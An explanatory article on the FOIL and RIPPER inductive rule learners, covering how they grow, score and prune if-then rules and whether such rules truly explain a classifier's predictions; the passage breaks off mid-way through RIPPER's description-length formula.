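# FOIL and RIPPER: how inductive rule learners work and whether their if-then rules explain a classifier's decisions

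## What a rule-based classifier is

Rule learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses examples that people have already sorted into classes to produce if-then rules for classifying new ones. *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (Quinlan, 1990) introduced FOIL (First Order Inductive Learner), and *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (Cohen, 1995) introduced RIPPER (Repeated Incremental Pruning to Produce Error Reduction). Researchers still use both, partly because people can read the rules these programs produce. Readers tend to take such a rule as the reason for a prediction, but whether they should depends a good deal on what they want the reason for.

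### Examples, conditions and coverage

A classifier is a procedure that assigns a class to a thing based on a description of it. A program learns one from a training set, which contains descriptions of things whose classes are already known. A typical example is Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 e-mails. It describes each e-mail with 57 numbers, called attributes, and labels it as spam or not spam. Forty-eight of the attributes give the percentage of the e-mail's words that match a particular word, such as "make", "business" or "money". Six give the percentage of its characters that match a particular character, such as the dollar sign, and three measure runs of capital letters. The text of the e-mails is not included.

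Nössig, Hell and Moser (2023) ran RIPPER on this collection in *A Voting Approach for Explainable Classification with Rule Learning*. One of the resulting rules predicts spam when "hp" makes up at most 0.5 per cent of an e-mail's words, "remove" at least 0.4 per cent, and "business" at least 0.5 per cent.

Each of the three tests is a condition. The rule covers an e-mail, or "fires", when the e-mail meets every condition. If a 200-word message contains "remove" once, "business" once and "hp" nowhere, the first two words each have a frequency of 0.5 per cent, so all three conditions hold and the classifier predicts spam. If the same message grew to 250 words without repeating any of these words, both frequencies would drop to 0.4 per cent. The condition on "remove" would still hold, but the one on "business" would fail, so this rule would no longer cover the message, though another rule might.

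A conjunction with no conditions covers every example, and a collection with no rules covers none (Clark and Niblett, 1989, *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*). Adding a condition to a rule can shrink its coverage but never widen it. *Rule Learning Algorithms*, the manual of the MLRL-Boomer rule-learning library, describes the region a rule covers as a box with sides parallel to the axes. The spam rule's box lies in a space of 57 dimensions and is bounded in only three, so the other 54 attributes can take any value. Because such a rule compares each attribute with a fixed number, it cannot express a comparison between attributes, such as "more 'remove' than 'business'".

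### Rule sets and rule lists

One rule rarely covers a whole class, so a classifier needs several rules and a way to combine them. When all the rules predict the same class, as RIPPER's do in a two-class problem like spam detection, an e-mail that matches any rule is classified as spam. An e-mail that matches none gets the class of the default rule, which has no conditions and usually predicts the most common class. The MLRL-Boomer manual gives an example of such a classifier for mushrooms. Eight rules, which can be applied in any order, predict "poisonous", one of them from a foul odour alone, and the default rule predicts "edible" for all other mushrooms.

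When rules predict different classes, two of them can fire on the same example and disagree. A rule list (also called a decision list) resolves this by order. The classifier tries the rules from the top and predicts the class of the first one that fires. Suppose the spam rule came after a rule that predicts legitimate mail whenever "meeting" makes up at least 1 per cent of the words. An e-mail could then meet all three conditions of the spam rule and still be classified as legitimate. A rule set has no order, so it needs another way to resolve conflicts. Clark and Niblett describe a learner that collects all the rules that fire and picks the class most common among the training examples those rules covered. Nössig and colleagues, who train a separate rule set for each class, pick the class of the longest rule that fires.

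Clark and Niblett thought that rule sets and rule lists both lose some readability. A rule set relies on a tie-break outside the rules, so the rules can't be read as strictly logical. In a rule list, the meaning of each rule depends on the rules above it, so a reader who looks at one rule alone misses some of its conditions. However, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) cites an argument by Lakkaraju and co-workers that rule sets are easier to interpret because a reader can take them apart into separate local patterns. That seems right for the mushrooms, but it is less convincing when the patterns conflict.

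The default rule is awkward in either arrangement. It may classify a mushroom as edible only because eight other rules failed to fire, which is weak support for the prediction. Nössig and colleagues avoid a default rule for roughly this reason, since they want a rule behind every prediction. When no rule fires, they predict the class of the rule with the largest share of its conditions met. A prediction may then rest on a rule that strictly does not apply, because only three of its four conditions are satisfied.

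### Learning one rule at a time

FOIL and RIPPER share an outer loop, which goes by the name of sequential covering or separate-and-conquer:

```
rules = empty
while examples of the target class remain:
    rule = a conjunction of conditions that covers some examples
           of the target class and few or none of the others
    add rule to rules
    remove the examples that rule covers
return rules
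```

FOIL and RIPPER build each rule's conjunction by starting with no conditions and adding one at a time. They choose each condition by a score called FOIL gain, which favours conditions that raise the target class's share of the examples covered. On the spam data, the first pass uses the whole training set and might yield the "remove" and "business" rule. The algorithm then discards the e-mails that rule covers and learns the next rule from the rest. A late rule therefore describes a pattern in the e-mails that earlier rules did not cover, and its accuracy on the full data may be quite different.

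Decision trees, the other classic family of readable classifiers, split all the data at once. In Quinlan's summary of this divide-and-conquer procedure, the learner makes a leaf if every training example has the same class. Otherwise it picks a test on one attribute, divides the examples by its outcome, and repeats the procedure on each part. Each path from the root to a leaf can be rewritten as an if-then rule, but all the rules from one tree then contain the root's attribute, whether or not it is relevant to the case. A covering learner starts afresh for each rule, so one rule can use "remove" and the next can use only capital letters.

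In return, a decision tree's paths never overlap and together cover every input, so the tree needs neither a tie-break nor a default rule. But the paths resemble one another. Nössig and colleagues measured this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, by counting the test images that fully or nearly satisfied rules for more than three different digits. This was true of 70 per cent of the images with a decision tree, 7 per cent with FOIL's rules and 4 per cent with RIPPER's.

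The covering loop is older than FOIL and RIPPER. Ryszard Michalski's AQ, from 1969, takes one example of the target class as a seed and searches for conjunctions that cover the seed and exclude every example of the other classes. This basic form of AQ fits the training data perfectly, which is a problem when some of the labels are wrong. Later versions handled wrong labels better, and Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) report in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* that its rules were as accurate as human experts in three medical domains. In CN2, Clark and Niblett dropped the seed and let a rule cover a few examples of the wrong class. They borrowed from ID3, a decision-tree learner, the idea of trying every possible test and scoring the results by entropy, a measure of how mixed the classes are. FOIL combines AQ's loop with an information-based score like ID3's and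 uses both to learn rules in first-order logic. In 1994 Fürnkranz and Widmer built IREP (Incremental Reduced Error Pruning), which adds pruning, the removal of conditions that do not help on held-back data. Cohen found IREP very fast but often less accurate than its tree-based rivals, and he modified it to make RIPPER.

### Rules about several objects

Each condition in the spam rule tests one number describing one e-mail. Quinlan objected that such attribute-value rules are poorly suited to concepts about how things are related. His example is the concept "two nodes are linked to each other" in a network with one-way links. If the network has at most ten nodes with at most three outgoing links each, a fixed table needs thirty attributes: A1, B1 and C1 for the nodes that node 1 links to, and so on up to node 10. For nodes 1 and 2 to link to each other, one of A1, B1 and C1 must equal 2 and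 one of A2, B2 and C2 must equal 1, which gives nine combinations. There are 45 pairs of nodes, so the full definition, which Quinlan calls "truly horrific", takes 405 conjunctions and stops working if an eleventh node is added.

In first-order logic the same concept takes one line:

```
linked-to-each-other(X, Y) <- linked-to(X, Y), linked-to(Y, X)
```

Here X and Y are variables that can stand for any nodes, and linked-to is a relation, given in the data as a list of the pairs it holds for. Each expression to the right of the arrow is a literal, the first-order counterpart of a condition. Logicians call a rule with one conclusion and a conjunction of such literals a Horn clause, and FOIL also allows negated literals. The rule applies to networks of any size. It covers pairs of nodes, whereas the spam rule covers single e-mails. If a variable appears on the right-hand side but not in the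 conclusion, the rule fires when at least one object in the data can take its place and make all the literals true.

Cohen saw it as an advantage of rule sets that they have a natural first-order version in the predicates of Prolog, a logic programming language. FOIL can also work on ordinary attribute tables. Nössig and colleagues use it that way, with conditions that only test whether an attribute equals some value. They first rounded the Spambase percentages to one decimal place, largely because testing for exact equality is not much use on finely graded numbers.

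### What a rule can explain

The case for reading rules as reasons starts from the fact that the rules are the classifier. A reader can apply them by hand and get the classifier's answer on every input. If "remove" falls from 0.4 to 0.3 per cent, for example, the spam rule stops firing. A readable account of a neural network, by contrast, has to be built separately from the weights that do the computing. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the general point that interpretable models supply their own explanations, and that these are faithful to what the model computes. Fürnkranz and colleagues add that the whole rule set is a global model, and the one rule that fires can serve as a local explanation of a single case.

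The claim is correct about the computation, but it is easy to read too broadly. The spam rule doesn't explain why the threshold is 0.4. RIPPER splits its data at random while it learns, so another run might have produced a different number. The claim also doesn't imply that anyone can keep two hundred such rules in mind.

Michalski (1983), in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, asked for more. His "comprehensibility postulate", quoted in full in Alonso, Castiello and Mencar's *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, requires a computer's inductions to be symbolic descriptions "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce" from the same observations. A reader should be able to understand each part as a single chunk and put it directly into natural language. Alonso and colleagues conclude that purely numerical methods such as neural networks fail the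 postulate unless someone processes their results further. It is less clear whether learned rules pass. The spam rule is symbolic, and each of its tests is easy to put into English, but no step in the covering loop compares a rule with what an expert would have written, and an expert on junk mail might not have thought of capping "hp" at half a per cent.

Fürnkranz and colleagues note that Michalski called the postulate "crucial", and they criticize the field for mostly taking the interpretability of rules for granted or equating it with brevity. They distinguish being able to apply a model from finding that it agrees with what one already knows. Their example is a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which anyone can apply but nobody would believe.

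Even a rule that met Michalski's standard could explain the wrong thing, because people who ask for an explanation may want to know any of three things: why this classifier gave its output, why some other model gave its output, or why the e-mail is in fact spam or the patient is in fact ill. The rule that fired is a strong candidate for explaining the classifier's own output, since its conditions are among those the classifier checked.

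Rules are much weaker explanations when they are used to explain another model's output. In this case, someone trains a simple model, a surrogate, to imitate a black box, and offers the surrogate's rules as the black box's reasons. Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary. If the surrogate agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. Even when their outputs match, the surrogate's rules can misdescribe how the black box works. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history and leave out race. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule that predicts arrest because the person is black. Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence that one model explains another,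 since two models can be right equally often about different people. Rudin reports that a three-rule list built on age, sex and prior offences predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use, which takes in more than 130 factors. The list fully explains its own predictions but does not show a defendant how COMPAS reached its score.

The third request concerns the world, and Rudin separates it from questions about how a model works. Nössig and colleagues conflate the two when they describe learned rules as "causal". The covering loop can establish only that certain conditions accompany a class in the training data. One of their RIPPER rules predicts diabetes when a patient's blood pressure lies between 70 and 80 and insulin between 140 and 170. This explains why the rule set predicted diabetes, but not why the patient would have the disease, because the figure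 is diastolic pressure and an ordinary reading of 70 to 80 does not cause diabetes. Similarly, the word "remove" does not make an e-mail spam. An e-mail is spam because somebody sent it in bulk to people who had not asked for it, and the word appears because such senders often offered to remove readers from their lists.

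## How FOIL learns first-order rules from relations

The rule for linked nodes covers pairs of nodes, so its training examples must be pairs too. Other rules need triples or longer ordered lists. Ordered lists of any length are called tuples, and a relation is a set of tuples. FOIL takes one target relation to define and any number of other relations that it may use in the definition. Quinlan explains the algorithm with a network of nine nodes, numbered 0 to 8, and ten one-way links. The target relation, can-reach, holds for a pair of nodes when a route along the links leads from the first to the second.

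| Node | Links to | Can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | none | none |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 |
| 4 | 5, 6 | 5, 6, 8 |
| 5 | none | none |
| 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 6, 8 | 6, 8 |
| 8 | none | none |

FOIL receives each relation as a list of pairs, so the links from node 0 become (0,1) and (0,3). The lists contain only true pairs, but FOIL also needs false pairs, because it tests a rule by checking whether the rule covers any of them. The false pairs usually come from the closed-world assumption, which counts any pair missing from the list as false. Nine nodes make 81 ordered pairs, including each node with itself. Nineteen are positive, so the other 62 are negative.

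Assuming that every unlisted tuple is false can produce a very large number of negative tuples. For the relation "joining list A to list B gives list C", Quinlan (1996), in *Learning First-Order Definitions of Functions*, counts 64,000 possible triples over 40 short lists, of which 142 are true. FOIL has to use all the rest as negative tuples or work from a sample of them. The assumption also makes FOIL treat true tuples as false if they are missing from the data. If someone left (0,8) off the can-reach list, FOIL would treat it as a pair with no route, and a correct definition would appear to make a mistake.

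### The two loops

FOIL's outer loop is the sequential covering described above. After finishing a rule, FOIL removes the positive tuples it covers from the training data, but keeps all the negative tuples because every rule has to avoid them.

The inner loop adds literals to a rule until it covers no negative tuple, and each new literal discards the tuples that fail it.

A literal can also introduce a new variable, which makes the tuples longer. Suppose the rule so far is can-reach(X1, X2) with no conditions, and FOIL adds linked-to(X1, X3). FOIL then replaces each pair with triples, one for every value of X3 that makes the literal true. Node 0 links to nodes 1 and 3, so the pair (0,2) becomes (0,2,1) and (0,2,3), and both triples keep the pair's positive label. Node 5 has no outgoing links, so every pair that starts with 5 disappears.

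### FOIL gain and the can-reach example

FOIL picks each literal by a score, FOIL gain:

```
I(T)  =  -log2( p / (p + n) )

gain  =  s × ( I(T) - I(T') )
```

T is the current collection of tuples, with p positive and n negative, and T' is the collection that would result from adding the literal. I(T) is the information, in bits, conveyed by learning that a tuple in T is positive. It is 2 bits if a quarter of the tuples are positive and 0 if all of them are. The factor s is the number of positive tuples in T with at least one extension that satisfies the literal. A literal therefore scores well if it raises the share of positives and also keeps many of them. If a quarter of the tuples are positive, a literal that keeps one positive tuple and no negatives gains 2 bits, while one that keeps fifty positives and raises their share to a half gains 50.

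At the start of the can-reach problem, 19 of 81 pairs are positive, so I(T) is 2.09 bits. All ten pairs that satisfy linked-to(X1, X2) are positive, so its gain is 10 × 2.09, or 20.9. The literal linked-to(X1, X3) keeps all 19 positives but also many negatives, so its gain is only 14.6. FOIL therefore chooses linked-to(X1, X2). This leaves no negative pairs and completes the first rule, which is that a node can reach any node it links to.

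Nine positive pairs remain, such as (0,4) and (3,8), whose nodes are two or more links apart. All 62 negatives remain too, so I(T) is 2.98 bits. This time linked-to(X1, X3) gains 8.8. It eliminates the 27 pairs that start from nodes 2, 5 and 8, which have no outgoing links, and turns the other 44 pairs into 72 triples, 18 positive and 54 negative. A quarter of the triples are positive, so I(T) is now 2.0 bits.

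For the next literal, Quinlan compares two candidates, each of which eliminates every negative triple and so brings the information down to zero. Ten positive triples satisfy can-reach(X3, X2), for a gain of 10 × 2.0 = 20.0. Six satisfy linked-to(X3, X2), for a gain of 12.0. FOIL takes the first. While it learns, it looks can-reach up in the list of known pairs, so it can use the relation inside its own definition before the definition is finished:

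```
can-reach(X1, X2) <- linked-to(X1, X2)
can-reach(X1, X2) <- linked-to(X1, X3), can-reach(X3, X2)
```

The two rules cover all 19 pairs. If FOIL had chosen linked-to(X3, X2), the second rule would have covered only pairs exactly two links apart, and FOIL would have needed more rules for the pairs three and four links apart.

The score counts triples, so (0,2) counts twice, once through node 1 and once through node 3. A pair weighs more the more ways it satisfies the rule. This does no harm here, but it means s can be larger than the number of examples a rule explains.

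Unlike the spam rule, this definition explains something beyond the program's own output. It gives the conditions under which one node is reachable from another in any network, while the list of 19 pairs describes only one network. But reachability has an exact definition for FOIL to find, and the data contained the one relation needed to state it.

### Keeping the search small and the rules finite

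At each step FOIL tries every relation with every combination of variables, in plain and negated form, along with tests of whether two variables are equal or unequal. Every literal must contain at least one variable already in the rule. This can still leave a great many candidates, but FOIL can skip some of them because of the form of its gain score.

FOIL looks first at literals with many new variables because scoring one can rule out its stricter versions. At one point, the second can-reach rule has 18 positive triples at 2.0 bits each. The literal linked-to(X2, X4), with X4 new, is true whenever X2 has any outgoing link, which holds for six positive triples. Replacing X4 with a variable already in the rule makes the literal stricter, so it can keep at most those six. Even if it removed every negative, its gain would be 6 × 2.0 = 12.0. If FOIL has already found can-reach(X3, X2), with a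 gain of 20.0, it can skip linked-to(X2, X1), linked-to(X2, X3) and linked-to(X2, X2) without scoring them.

Rules that use their own conclusion as a condition can also make a program loop forever, as "X1 can reach X2 if X2 can reach X1" would. An early version of FOIL only barred a rule from calling itself with identical arguments, so it still allowed a rule in which R(true) depends on R(false) and R(false) depends on R(true).

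The 1990 version looks for an ordering instead. In Quinlan's network, no route returns to its start, which means the nodes can be ordered so that every link leads from an earlier node to a later one. Once the rule contains linked-to(X1, X3), X3 must come after X1. Each recursive call to can-reach(X3, X2) therefore starts at a later node and the recursion must end, so FOIL allows this literal but rejects can-reach(X2, X1). A link from node 8 back to node 0 would make this ordering impossible, and FOIL would then reject can-reach(X3, X2), which the definition needs. The finished definition is still true of a network with loops, but a Prolog program that runs it there may never stop.

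The check applies to one relation at a time. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1993), in *FOIL*, describe a run in which FOIL had to define even-length and odd-length lists in terms of each other. It found that a list is even if adding an element gives an odd list, and odd if removing one gives an even list. Both rules are correct, but together they form an endless loop.

### When FOIL stops, and what it removes

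Real data contain errors, and a rule that excludes every negative tuple may need several literals that only fit those errors. FOIL limits a rule's length by requiring that stating the rule take no more bits than listing the positive tuples it covers. Quinlan bases this limit on the minimum description length principle, which favours the theory that allows the shortest total description of the data.

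Identifying p of the N tuples in a training set takes log2(N) bits plus log2 of the number of ways to choose p items from N. If a rule covers 10 of 81 tuples, that is 6.3 + 40.8, or about 47 bits. A literal takes 1 bit to specify whether it is negated, log2 of the number of relations to specify which one it uses, and log2 of the number of possible argument lists to specify its variables. The can-reach problem has two relations, and there are eight ways to fill the arguments of linked-to with at least one old variable, so the first literal takes 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 bits. For a rule with n literals, FOIL subtracts log2(n!) from the total because the order of the literals does not matter.

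The first can-reach rule uses about 5 of the 47 bits it is allowed. A rule that covered a single pair would be allowed only 12.7 bits, enough for about two literals.

FOIL does not add any literal that would put the rule over budget. If no more literals fit and the rule still covers some negative tuples, FOIL keeps it only if it is at least 85 per cent accurate, a threshold that Quinlan does not justify. If no further rule fits the budget, FOIL leaves the remaining positive tuples uncovered and warns the user that the definition is imperfect. Quinlan shows this on Eleusis, a card game in which players work out a secret rule about which card may follow which. From one layout, FOIL learned that a player may put down a higher card of the preceding suit. It learned the other half of the secret rule, which allows a lower card of the following suit, only when the layout had two more correct cards.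 The first result was correct, but only the warning would have shown a reader that it was incomplete.

Once a rule is complete, FOIL drops a literal if the shorter rule still covers all the same positive tuples and no additional negative ones. A literal that looked useful early on may turn out to be unnecessary or make the rule too narrow. For example, while learning how to join two lists, FOIL added a literal that restricted one rule to cases where the first list had exactly two elements. Removing it gave the general rule.

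The trimming removes conditions that a rule does not need to fit the training data, even if they matter to the concept. For example, FOIL's definition of an arch does not require both uprights to support the lintel, because no negative example made that necessary.

### Tests on family trees and chess

Quinlan tried FOIL on six kinds of problem but tested the rules on unseen cases in only two. The first came from Geoffrey Hinton, who in 1986 trained a neural network on two family trees of twelve people each. The task was to answer questions like "who are Colin's aunts?" (Margaret and Jennifer). There are 104 such questions, and an answer counts as correct only if it is right about all 24 people. In each of 20 trials with different random splits, FOIL learned from 100 questions and answered the other four. It got 78 of 80 right. Hinton's network got 7 of 8 right over two runs.

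Eight answers are too few to rank the two methods. The problem also suits FOIL because the two families have exactly the same structure. A held-out question about one family usually has a counterpart about the other in the training data, and a rule with variables applies to both unchanged.

The chess test is harder. The board holds a white king, a white rook and a black king, and the program has to classify the position as legal or illegal. Quinlan describes these as positions with Black to move, but the learned rules make sense only if it is White's turn, when the black king may not already be in check. The target relation has six arguments, the row and column of each piece, and the only other relations hold when one row or column is next to another or less than it. About 34 per cent of positions are illegal, so always answering "legal" would be right about 66 per cent of the time.

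From 100 positions FOIL learned rules that classified 92.5 per cent of 10,000 unseen positions correctly, averaged over ten trials. From 1,000 positions it reached 99.4 per cent. Two earlier rule learners, CIGOL and DUCE, managed 77.2 and 33.7 per cent from 100 positions. On its first trial with 100 positions, FOIL produced five rules. With descriptive names in place of its single-letter variables (WK for the white king, R for the rook, BK for the black king), they read:

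```
illegal <- R_row = BK_row
illegal <- R_col = BK_col
illegal <- adjacent(WK_col, BK_col), adjacent(WK_row, BK_row)
illegal <- WK_row = BK_row, WK_col = BK_col
illegal <- WK_row = R_row, WK_col = R_col
```

The learned rules classify a position as illegal if the black king shares a row or column with the rook, if the kings are diagonal neighbours, or if the white king shares a square with another piece. They cover 30 of the 32 illegal positions in the training sample and classify more than 95 per cent of unseen positions correctly.

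A chess player will recognise these rules as nearly the real reasons a position is illegal. But if the white king stands between the rook and the black king, there is no check, and the first or second rule still fires. If the kings stand side by side in the same row, the position is illegal, but the third rule misses it because it requires different rows. Because the rules are readable, a person who knows the subject can find these errors without running a test. This is easier in chess because players already know the true rule, while nobody has a comparable standard for most of the things people want to classify.

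### Where greedy search fails

FOIL searches greedily, taking the best literal at each step without going back to try the others. Quinlan regarded this as the system's most glaring weakness and built a small example to show it. In it, the target P holds for the numbers 1 and 2 but not for 3 and 4. The relations A, B and C each assign t or f to every number, and Q holds only for t.

| Number | In P? | A | B | C |
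|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | t | t | f |
| 2 | yes | f | t | t |
| 3 | no | t | f | f |
| 4 | no | f | f | t |

The correct rule is P(X1) <- B(X1, X2), Q(X2), which means a number is in P if B assigns it t. But the first literal has to introduce X2, and A, B and C all have zero gain at that step. Each gives every number exactly one value, so there are still four tuples, half of them positive. If FOIL chooses A, then adding Q(X2) leaves numbers 1 and 3, one positive and one negative. In Quinlan's words, FOIL "paints itself into a corner". FOIL could still recover with a longer rule by adding B(X1, X3) and Q(X3), but B and C have zero gain at that step too, so the score doesn't favor B.

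FOIL scores one literal at a time, so it can overlook the first literal, which is useful only because of the second. To address this, Quinlan proposed beam search, which keeps the best few partial rules at each step, and checkpoints, which record near-ties so that the program can return to them.

It is less clear how much greedy search hurts results in practice. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) notes that when researchers could compute the best possible model, greedy methods were often optimal or close to it. This finding comes from decision trees on ordinary attribute tables, where a test rarely depends on a second one to be useful. It is weak evidence about first-order rules, where a literal may serve only to introduce a variable.

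### What later versions changed

The main remedy required less computation than beam search. In *Determinate Literals in Inductive Logic Programming* (1991), Quinlan borrowed an idea from GOLEM, a rival system. A literal is determinate if it introduces a new variable whose value is fixed by the variables already in the rule. More exactly, every positive tuple must have exactly one extension that satisfies the literal, and every negative tuple at most one. Adding such a literal loses no positive tuples and does not increase the total number of tuples, so it adds little computation even if it turns out to be useless.

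Later versions of FOIL add the literal with the highest gain if that gain is at least about 80 per cent of the maximum possible. Otherwise they add all the determinate literals at once. If there are none, they add the literal with the highest positive gain, and if no literal has positive gain, they add the first one that introduces a new variable.

The P example shows why this helps, if we ignore the encoding limit, which the example can't satisfy with only four numbers. A, B and C are all determinate, so FOIL adds A(X1, X2), B(X1, X3) and C(X1, X4) together. Adding Q(X3) then removes both negatives and keeps both positives, which is the maximum gain. The final trimming removes A and C because nothing else uses the variables they introduced, leaving the correct rule.

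Determinate literals do not help when a literal has several possible values, as linked-to(X1, X3) does for node 0. Kijsirikul and colleagues (1991), in *Efficient Learning of Logic Programs with Non-Determinant, Non-Discriminating Literals*, built CHAM for such cases, with a score that also credits a literal for bringing the rule closer to its goal. FOIL itself acquired a limited form of checkpoint, which it returns to only when it cannot complete a rule, not to look for a better one.

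The 1990 version of FOIL treated all constants as names, so it could not test whether a number was large. By 1993, FOIL could compare a numeric variable with another variable or with a threshold it chose itself. A rule could therefore require "remove" to be more frequent than "business", which the spam rule's fixed thresholds cannot express. Users could also mark certain constants, such as the empty list, as allowed in rules.

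Quinlan and Cameron-Jones tested this version on 18 list-handling exercises from a Prolog textbook. They kept the relations from all earlier exercises available, so FOIL had many irrelevant ones to search through. They ran each exercise on two collections of lists, and FOIL found a correct definition in 22 of the 36 runs. Several of the failed runs produced definitions that worked only on the lists in the data.

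In *Induction of Logic Programs*, Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995) used FOIL to learn a definition of a "simple" list, one with at most one element, from data containing all lists of up to three elements. FOIL learned that a list is simple if joining it to itself gives a list. This rule is short, easy to follow and perfectly accurate on the data. A two-element list joined to itself has four elements, and no list that long was included. But the rule doesn't explain what makes a list simple, because it depends on the data stopping at three elements. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones then added a special constant for results that fall outside the data and barred any literal that would produce it. After that, FOIL found the correct definition.

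The same paper also addresses readability. FOIL's rule for sorting a one-element list was correct, but it sorted an empty list along the way and reassembled the result, so few people would have recognised what it did. Later versions of FOIL look for equalities that always hold when a rule fires, add them to the rule and then trim it again. The sorting rule then reduces to the statement that a one-element list is its own sorted version. The rule still covers the same cases, so this step improves the explanation without changing the classifier's decisions.

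People still use FOIL. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) applies it, with the same gain formula, to learn separate rules for recognising compromised and legitimate business accounts. In borderline cases, each rule becomes a yes-or-no input to a naive Bayes model, which combines the evidence into a probability. A rule that fires is therefore only part of the reason for the decision.

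FOIL's most important weakness in ordinary classification was overfitting, or learning accidental patterns in the training data. On plain attribute tables, Quinlan and Cameron-Jones found FOIL slightly more accurate than C4.5, Quinlan's decision-tree learner, but its rules were often more complicated. They concluded that the encoding limit does not prevent overfitting well enough. Two successors, mFOIL and FOSSIL, replaced the limit with statistical criteria and learned shorter, more accurate definitions than FOIL on chess data with a moderate number of errors added. RIPPER grows its rules with an attribute-value version of FOIL's inner loop and relies on pruning against held-back data to limit overfitting.

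## How RIPPER grows, prunes and revises rules

RIPPER limits overfitting with a method derived from reduced error pruning, a technique for decision trees. In the version for rules, the learner holds back some examples and builds a rule set that overfits the rest. It then deletes whichever condition or rule most lowers the error on the held-back examples, and repeats this until every possible deletion would raise the error. On noisy data, the learner builds a very large rule set and then deletes most of it. Fürnkranz and Widmer's IREP avoids this wasted work by pruning each rule as soon as it is complete. Cohen created RIPPER by changing IREP's pruning score and its test for when to stop, and by adding a final pass that revises the rules.

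### Growing and pruning one rule

With two classes, IREP works as follows. A positive example is one that belongs to the class the rules predict.

```
rules = empty
while positive examples remain:
    split the remaining examples at random:
        2/3 growing set, 1/3 pruning set
    grow a rule on the growing set
    prune the rule on the pruning set
    if more than half the pruning examples it covers are negative:
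        return rules
    add the rule to rules
    remove every example the rule covers
return rules
```

Like FOIL, IREP grows a rule by adding conditions chosen by FOIL gain, until the rule covers no negative example in the growing set. A condition can require a particular value, such as a foul odour, or set an upper or lower limit on a number. Cohen's program tries every value in the training data as a limit, so a limit such as 0.4 for "remove" is always a frequency found in some training e-mail.

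RIPPER can prune the rule only by cutting conditions off its end. Suppose it had added the three conditions of the spam rule in the order "hp", "remove", "business". It could drop "business", or both "remove" and "business", but it could not drop "hp" and keep the other two, even if they had made the cap on "hp" unnecessary. FOIL can trim a literal from anywhere in a rule, so its rules are less likely to contain unnecessary conditions of this kind.

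IREP then removes every example the rule covers, including the negatives, which FOIL would keep. Once one rule has classified a legitimate e-mail as spam, later rules can't correct the mistake, so covering that e-mail again adds no further error.

Cohen chose the 50 per cent test. Fürnkranz and Widmer's main version of IREP stopped as soon as a rule was less accurate than always predicting "negative". If 90 per cent of the pruning examples were legitimate e-mails, a spam rule that was right 85 per cent of the time would end the search. Cohen found that IREP did noticeably better with the looser test.

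### The pruning score

IREP scores each shortened version of a rule on the pruning set and keeps the best. RIPPER does the same with a different score:

```
IREP's score    =  ( p + (N - n) ) / ( P + N )

RIPPER's score  =  ( p - n ) / ( p + n )
```

P and N are the numbers of positive and negative examples in the pruning set, and p and n are the numbers of each that the rule covers. IREP's score is the accuracy the rule would have if it were the whole classifier.

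Cohen compares a rule that covers 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives with one that covers 1,000 positives and one negative. On a pruning set with 3,000 examples of each class, the first rule classifies 4,000 of the 6,000 examples correctly and the second 3,999. IREP therefore chooses the first rule, although a third of the examples that rule covers are negative. RIPPER chooses the second, because its metric gives the first rule a score of 0.33 and the second 0.998.

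IREP's score goes wrong because a rule is only part of a classifier. Later rules can still cover the 1,000 positives that the second rule misses, but they can't remove the first rule's 1,000 false positives.

More data does not solve the problem. Cohen shows this with an artificial concept in which an example is positive if *a* and *b* are true, or *a* and *c*, or *a*, *d* and *e*. The data contained no errors, yet IREP's rules had an error rate of 9.5 per cent whether it learned from 100 examples or 100,000.

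It is possible to work out where this figure comes from, assuming each of the five attributes is true half the time. Of the 32 possible combinations, 13 are positive. The condition with the highest gain is *a*, followed by *b* (or *c*, which ties with it). The rule "*a* and *b*" covers no negatives, so growing ends there and pruning begins:

| Version of the rule | Positives covered | Negatives covered | IREP's score | RIPPER's score |
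|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 8 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| *a* | 13 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| no conditions | 13 | 19 | 0.41 | -0.19 |

IREP prunes the rule to *a*, which covers all the positives, so it stops with one rule that is wrong on 3 of the 32 combinations, or 9.4 per cent. A larger sample would only make the same scores more precise. With RIPPER's score, pruning keeps "*a* and *b*", and the learner goes on to find the other two rules.

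IREP's single rule is also a poor explanation. Although it is easy to read and usually right, it would lead a reader to conclude that *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* are irrelevant.

The new score also has a weakness. It equals 2p/(p + n) - 1, so it ranks rules only by the share of covered examples that are positive. *RIPPER*, a set of lecture slides from the University of South Florida, points out that a rule covering one positive and no negatives therefore beats a rule covering 1,000 positives and one negative. Fürnkranz and Widmer had already tried p/(p + n), which gives the same ranking, in a variant called IREP2. In Cohen's tests, IREP2 was no more accurate on average than IREP, apart from a large improvement on one mushroom dataset. So on real data the new score probably helped mainly in combination with the new stopping rule.

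### Stopping by description length

The 50 per cent test often stops IREP too early when a concept needs many rules that each cover only a few examples. Suppose a rule is right 70 per cent of the time but covers only three examples in the pruning set. There is about a 22 per cent chance that at least two of the three are negative, which would make IREP stop. With five such rules to learn, the chance that at least one fails the test is about 70 per cent.

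After adding each rule, RIPPER computes the description length of the whole rule set. This is the number of bits in a message that gives the class labels of the training examples to someone who already has their attribute values. The message contains the rules, followed by a list of the examples they get wrong. A new rule lengthens the first part, and a useful one also shortens the second. FOIL's encoding limit, by contrast, applies to each rule separately.

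Cohen takes the encoding from Quinlan's work on C4.5. Its basic formula gives the cost of pointing out k items in a list of n, when the recipient expects a fraction q of them:

```
S(n, k, q)  =  k × log2(1/q)  +  (n - k) × log2(1/(1 - q))

cost of a rule  =  0.5 × ( ||k|| + S(n, k, k/n) )
```
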